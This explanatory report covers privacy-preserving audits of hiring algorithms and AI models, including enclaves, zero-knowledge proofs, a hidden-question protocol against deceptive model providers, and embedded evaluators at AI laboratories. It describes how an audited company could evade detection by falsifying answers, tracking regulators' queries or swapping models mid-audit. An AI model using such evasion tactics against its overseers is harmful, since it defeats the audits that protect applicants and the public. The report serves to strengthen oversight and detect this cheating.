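A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer's processor. It keeps a program's data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, the parties check a statement, signed by the chip, that identifies the program running inside. The hiring company could then load its model, and the auditor could load its made-up CVs. Only the selection rates would come out, so neither side would see what the other had loaded.

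Programs run at close to normal speed on this hardware and can perform almost any calculation. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, for example by measuring how long operations take. The hardware also provides no output privacy unless the program adds noise or otherwise limits its results.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the hiring company knows its applicants' groups, it could first publish a short code, called a commitment, that fixes its records without revealing them. It could then prove that group B's selection rate in those records is at least 80% of group A's. If this were false, the company would have only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passed.

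The proof covers only the records the company committed to. If the company left out 1,000 rejected applicants before making the commitment, the proof would still be valid. Group B's ratio is exactly 0.80, so even a yes-or-no answer can expose someone. If one of the group's successful applicants withdrew, the ratio would fall to 0.797 and the company could no longer prove its statement. Anyone who knew she belonged to group B would then learn that the model had selected her.

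### OpenMined's pilots

Pilots with outside researchers have used a simpler method, the remote programs described earlier in the Dailymotion example. OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* describes the wider project, which grew out of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. By November 2023, OpenMined had also installed its software at LinkedIn. Four outside researchers used the software to query records of how people had interacted with the two platforms' recommendations, and received only differentially private results.

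This provides output privacy but hides nothing from the platform, which could read both its own records and the researchers' questions. The platform also set the privacy budget, ε. A dishonest platform could have altered the data or chosen an ε so small that no disparity would show.

OpenMined concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. Pilots with four researchers at two platforms are weak evidence for so broad a claim, especially since the software was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. The pilots do show that a company can answer an outsider's questions without handing over its records or requiring a visit to its offices.

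### Cost, trust and room to explore

| Method | Speed and cost | What the parties must trust | What an auditor can explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection with sums | Slower than ordinary addition, with one run per group | That both sides enter true data | Counts and totals |
| LinkedIn's homomorphic encryption | Testing costs at least ten times as much as usual | That the two teams don't pool their data | Averages and rates programmed in advance |
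| Secret shares | 1.78 million applications in 46 minutes, after five months of development | That the company and the third party don't collude | Metrics programmed in advance, including for combined attributes |
| Trusted execution environment | Close to normal speed | The chip and the program | Anything the approved program allows |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Often far slower than the calculation it proves | That the committed records are complete and true | Only statements the company agrees to prove |
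| Remote programs, as in OpenMined's pilots | Normal speed, plus any time for review | The platform's data and its handling of the program | Questions the platform accepts, within the privacy budget |

All of these methods give the auditor less freedom than an enclave does. Someone who can read the records may notice that half of group B's applications lack a postcode, or that the company stored the same person twice. In an encrypted calculation, such errors affect the result unnoticed. LinkedIn's staff had the same difficulty testing their own system, because they could not look at the encrypted values to see what had gone wrong.

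Every method in the table is vulnerable to false data. The auditor could ask the company to commit to its records before the audit, then contact a random sample of applicants and compare their rejection letters with the recorded decisions. This would expose a few applicants to the auditor but catch widespread falsification, which encryption cannot detect.

For the basic hiring table, the auditor needs only six counts, so even a slow method would be fast enough. Encryption is worth the extra work when no organisation may see both the applicants' groups and the company's decisions, or when applicants would not trust an organisation that saw both. When an agency can lawfully receive the company's records, as Statistics Netherlands did from DUO, ordinary linkage takes less work and lets the agency's staff check the data for errors. In both cases, the totals need the same protection before the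 company or the public sees them.

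## Who controls the data, the protection and the findings

An enclave can stop applicants' records from leaking, and encryption can hide their demographic groups from the company. Neither prevents the company from refusing an awkward question or removing a paragraph from the auditor's report. The value of an audit therefore also depends on who decides which questions the auditor can ask and what the report includes.

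### Four powers

Whoever holds the data can grant or end the auditor's access, and whoever chooses the sample decides which people and decisions the auditor sees. The party that sets the privacy budget, minimum cell size or other protections also determines how small a disparity the auditor can detect, and the party that controls publication decides what everyone else learns from the audit.

| Power | Statistical agency | Voluntary company audit | Audit required by law |
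|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the data | The agency | The company | Usually the company, which may have to hand data over |
| Choosing the sample | The agency | Usually the company | The regulator, or the company within legal limits |
| Setting the protection | The agency, unless the government overrules it | Usually the company | The regulator, or the company within legal limits |
| Deciding what to publish | The agency, within confidentiality law | The company, unless a contract gives the auditor this right | The regulator, or the law if it prescribes what a report must contain |

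A statistical agency can have all four powers without much danger of bias because it rarely has a stake in the result. A company that volunteers for an audit often has all four powers and a stake in the result. Requiring the audit by law may not change this much. New York City's law on hiring tools specifies what the published summary must contain, but the employer still holds the records, hires the auditor and decides whether the law covers its tool.

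### How privacy can serve as cover

Zaccour and colleagues observe that auditors get data mainly on the terms of the organization being audited, rather than according to what the research needs. A company can share poor data, take credit for cooperating and keep its disparities hidden. Selective disclosure can make a biased model look fair even if nobody lies. The company chooses what to share, a privacy rule removes some of the detail, and the auditor truthfully reports finding no clear disparity in the remaining data.

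Poor access also makes an unfavourable finding easier to dismiss. After ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, the tool's maker and some academics disputed ProPublica's methods. Zaccour and colleagues blame such disputes largely on auditors' limited access. That explanation is only partly convincing for COMPAS, because the two sides also disagreed about which parity metric to use, and more data would not have settled that. In another of their examples, corporate pressure ended the non-profit AlgorithmWatch's investigation of Instagram's algorithms.

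A company that cites privacy may well be sincere, since group C's members are easy to expose. Outsiders can rarely tell what the motive is, but they can ask whether the company chose the protection before it saw the results and whether it applies the same rule to favorable and unfavorable figures.

It also helps if the company defines in advance what counts as a privacy harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) does this for studies of conversations with its chatbot. It states that an unflattering finding about how people use Claude "is a research result, not a privacy harm". But its list of harms includes revealing an organisation's secret plans, which it acknowledges is a commercial concern rather than a personal privacy one.

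### Securing the sample and the evidence

The auditor, not the company, should draw the sample. The company could supply a complete list of application numbers without personal details, and the auditor could pick from it at random. The auditor also needs to check that nothing is missing from the list, because data Facebook gave researchers left out half of its American users. To do this, the auditor could separately recruit 30 people who applied and look for their applications on the list. If a tenth of all applications are missing at random, the chance that at least one of the 30 is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

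Keeping a copy of the records outside the company protects them from later changes. In the Dutch linkage, Statistics Netherlands held the records while it produced the tables. A hiring company could deposit each month's decisions with an outside custodian before anyone announces an audit. If that would expose too much, the company could deposit only a cryptographic commitment to the decisions, and the auditor could later check the records against that commitment.

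The model also needs to stay the same throughout an audit. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) mention a study of Facebook in 2020 during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. A company being audited could commit to a copy of its model on the day the audit starts and prove that every result came from that copy.

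Beers and Toner describe how Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested part of this idea. The two organizations put a model and a set of biology questions in a trusted execution environment, which certified that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours, but it used GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, and the questions were public too. Checks to stop a company from deleting logs or substituting a different model were still only planned when Beers and Toner wrote.

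### Hiding the auditor's questions

A company that knows which cases an auditor is testing may handle them with special care. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. The regulators' searches then made the platform look better than it was.

Their protocol hides the auditor's questions among many others:

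1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of test cases, such as invented CVs.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a commitment to the answers, so it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and retrieves only those answers, without the company learning which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the parity metric. It also looks at a few check cases for which it already knows the model's true answer, perhaps because it submitted the same CVs through the company's public website.

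The third step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the model's answers to four CVs are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the digits 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the company. The company multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted digit and adds up the products without decrypting anything. The total is the third answer, which only the auditor can read. In tests, one retrieval took about a millisecond from the smallest database and less than four seconds from the largest.

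Godinot and colleagues used three real datasets to calculate how many answers a dishonest company would have to falsify to hide half of a disparity, and the chance that 50 check cases would expose the falsification. The auditor used half of the full set of test cases.

| Data and attribute | Smaller group's share | False answers needed, ordinary audit | False answers needed, hidden questions | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden questions |
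|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 34% | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), gender | 19% | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 40% | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 8% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions often roughly doubles the chance of detection, but this helps little when that chance is tiny to begin with. The number of check cases matters just as much. With five check cases instead of 50, the chance of detection for race in the COMPAS data is 21% even when the questions are hidden.

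In the hiring audit, three false decisions would be enough to raise group C's ratio to 0.80. If the auditor verified the decisions on 50 randomly chosen applicants out of the 10,000, it would have a 1.5% chance of finding at least one of the three. If it verified 20 of the 50 applicants in group C, the chance would be 79%. Checks are therefore most useful in the smallest group. Godinot and colleagues also recommend including enough people from every group, which is easy with invented CVs.

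They consider the protocol a proof of concept. The company still knows the full set of test cases and could treat them all differently from real applications. An auditor could prevent this by sending encrypted CVs for the model to score, but running a model on encrypted inputs is slow and often requires changing the model.

### Penalties and EU regulators' powers

These checks make cheating easier to detect, but they deter a company only if it faces consequences when caught. Statistical agencies aim their penalties at researchers who leak data. An audit also needs penalties for the data holder, who has more reason to cheat.

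Auditors also need a way to overcome a refusal. Beers and Toner point out that in every use of OpenMined's system up to then, the model's owner could turn down any question. They want legislation that makes owners accept important research, and legal protection for auditors against companies that might sue them or lock them out of their accounts. One American proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have required social media companies to give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

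The EU's AI Act gives regulators powers of this kind. Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets, as far as they need them for their work. Under Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation and, if that is not enough, ask for a test of the system. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

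These powers will have little effect on hiring tools before 2 December 2027, because the 2026 omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for such uses from August 2026. A tool on the market by then will generally be covered only if its design later changes significantly. Article 74 also refers to the data used to develop a system, not to the decisions an employer later makes with it, so an authority that wanted the hiring company's 10,000 applications would probably have to use its more general power to demand information about compliance.

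The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly and appoint independent experts to help. An outside auditor can't invoke any of these powers alone, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act's route for vetted researchers.

### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

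Some AI laboratories have voluntarily given outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that this access had begun with a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI and publishes its own results.

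The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. METR might encounter customer data, since the redaction categories include it, but this doesn't guarantee access to users' conversations.

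OpenAI's arrangements give outsiders less control. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people, who may publicly explain the limits on their work.

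Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in more detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models and read selected internal evaluations, safety documents and transcripts from earlier training and test runs. The listed materials do not include users' conversations. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

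Transluce itself says this is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) makes the same comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but has not kept Altman's promise.

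Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also pointed to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thought that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic later promised not to veto reports, which answers part of this criticism, but METR's access still depends on the company's consent.

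A dispute in Britain shows how redactions can limit even an evaluator with good access. METR had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and a parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted parts could help competitors, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

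Byrne's request separates publishing a finding from letting an overseer read it. A bias audit could do the same by giving a regulator the full report under a duty of confidentiality and the public a protected version. Evaluators can also state whether redactions affect their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

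### Research on users' conversations

None of these evaluators set out to measure discrimination between groups of users. A bias auditor would learn more from a separate project, in which Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR study about 250,000 conversations each. The teams chose the questions and could publish inconvenient results. They used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, which showed them only summaries and counts.

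In these studies, Anthropic held the conversations, drew the samples, set the minimum group sizes and had the final say on which results to share. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the topic groups in each study and told the researchers why. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because staff strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading results. The decision may well have been right, but nobody outside Anthropic could check it because the researchers could not read the conversations.

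Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London test the protection. They spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though they linked one topic group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially. This is a sensible response to the weakness, but it will also make small groups of users harder to study, so privacy protection can hide a disparity even when a company has no bad motive.

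### How sworn status compares

A researcher with sworn status at the US Census Bureau sees much more personal data than these evaluators do. The Bureau also checks the researcher's results before release, but it has little to gain from hiding a disparity at an outside company, whereas a laboratory that redacts a report is editing findings about itself.

The Bureau's sworn researchers face criminal penalties if they leak data, but the AI laboratories rely mainly on agreements between the company and the evaluator, to which users are not a party. However, the Bureau forbids researchers to use its records for regulation, while the laboratories' evaluators are there to examine the company. A bias auditor needs the access to records that the Bureau gives its researchers, the same penalties for leaks, and METR's freedom to criticise the company it examines.

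### When governments overrule an agency

If the company shouldn't hold the audit data, a statistical agency could, but a government can overrule its own agency. The Second War Powers Act lifted the confidentiality of US census records in 1942. The following year, the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as Margo Anderson and William Seltzer documented in 2007.

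More recently, the US government has intervened over statistical agencies' findings and methods. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, and alleged without evidence that the figures were rigged. The Commerce Department's 2026 ban on adding statistical noise overrode the Census Bureau's own choice of how to protect people's data.

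A company's managers can overrule their staff more easily than this, and usually without anyone outside noticing. So an agency is still a better custodian than a private company that is being audited. A government auditee, such as DUO, may answer to the same ministers as the agency. Statistics Netherlands still produced figures that embarrassed the Dutch government, so such an audit can work when the agency's independence is secure.

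The agency, the auditor and the company could agree in public, before the audit, on the tables, the privacy protection and the auditor's right to publish. A minister could still change the terms, but the public would be able to see the change. The agency should also delete the linked file soon after the audit so that a later government can't misuse it. Deletion makes the audit harder to repeat, but if the agency keeps a cryptographic commitment to the file, it can still check later whether a reconstructed copy matches the original.

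Agencies may not want the job. An agency that helps build discrimination cases against employers could lose some of the trust its surveys depend on, even if it never reveals an individual's answer.

### A separate data intermediary

A data intermediary is an independent organisation that holds data for others and lets approved users analyse them under fixed rules. In 2023 the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation explored using intermediaries for demographic data. Job applicants could give their origin or disability status once to an intermediary instead of to every employer, and each employer would send the intermediary its decisions for an audit. The EU's Data Governance Act already requires commercial data intermediaries to stay neutral and bars them from using the data for their own purposes.

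An intermediary could also combine data from several employers, which would help with the small number of applicants from group C. If 16 companies used the same hiring tool and each had 50 applicants from group C, the auditor would have 800, slightly more than the 770 needed to measure C's selection rate as precisely as B's. The auditor could use the combined figure to test the tool, but not to identify which employer used it badly.

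But such an organisation would hold a list of people's sensitive attributes and the jobs they had applied for, which would attract hackers and governments. Courts could order it to hand over data, as one ordered OpenAI to hand over chat logs. It could also go bankrupt, as the genetic testing company 23andMe did in 2025, when its customers' genetic data became an asset for sale.

An intermediary funded by fees from the companies it helps to audit has a reason to set rules that suit them. A levy on all employers that use automated hiring tools would weaken that incentive, but it would need legislation. In Europe, transferring the data to the intermediary might also need legislation, because Article 4a bans giving other parties access. Without it, the intermediary would have to collect the attributes itself on another legal basis, probably consent, and many applicants might decline. In the survey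 by He and colleagues, job seekers were much more comfortable with a research centre storing their data than with a specialised company doing so.

Secret sharing could split each answer between the intermediary and a statistical agency, so that a hacker, a buyer or a minister who obtained only one share would learn nothing about the answer. If both organisations were in the same country, its government could still demand both shares.
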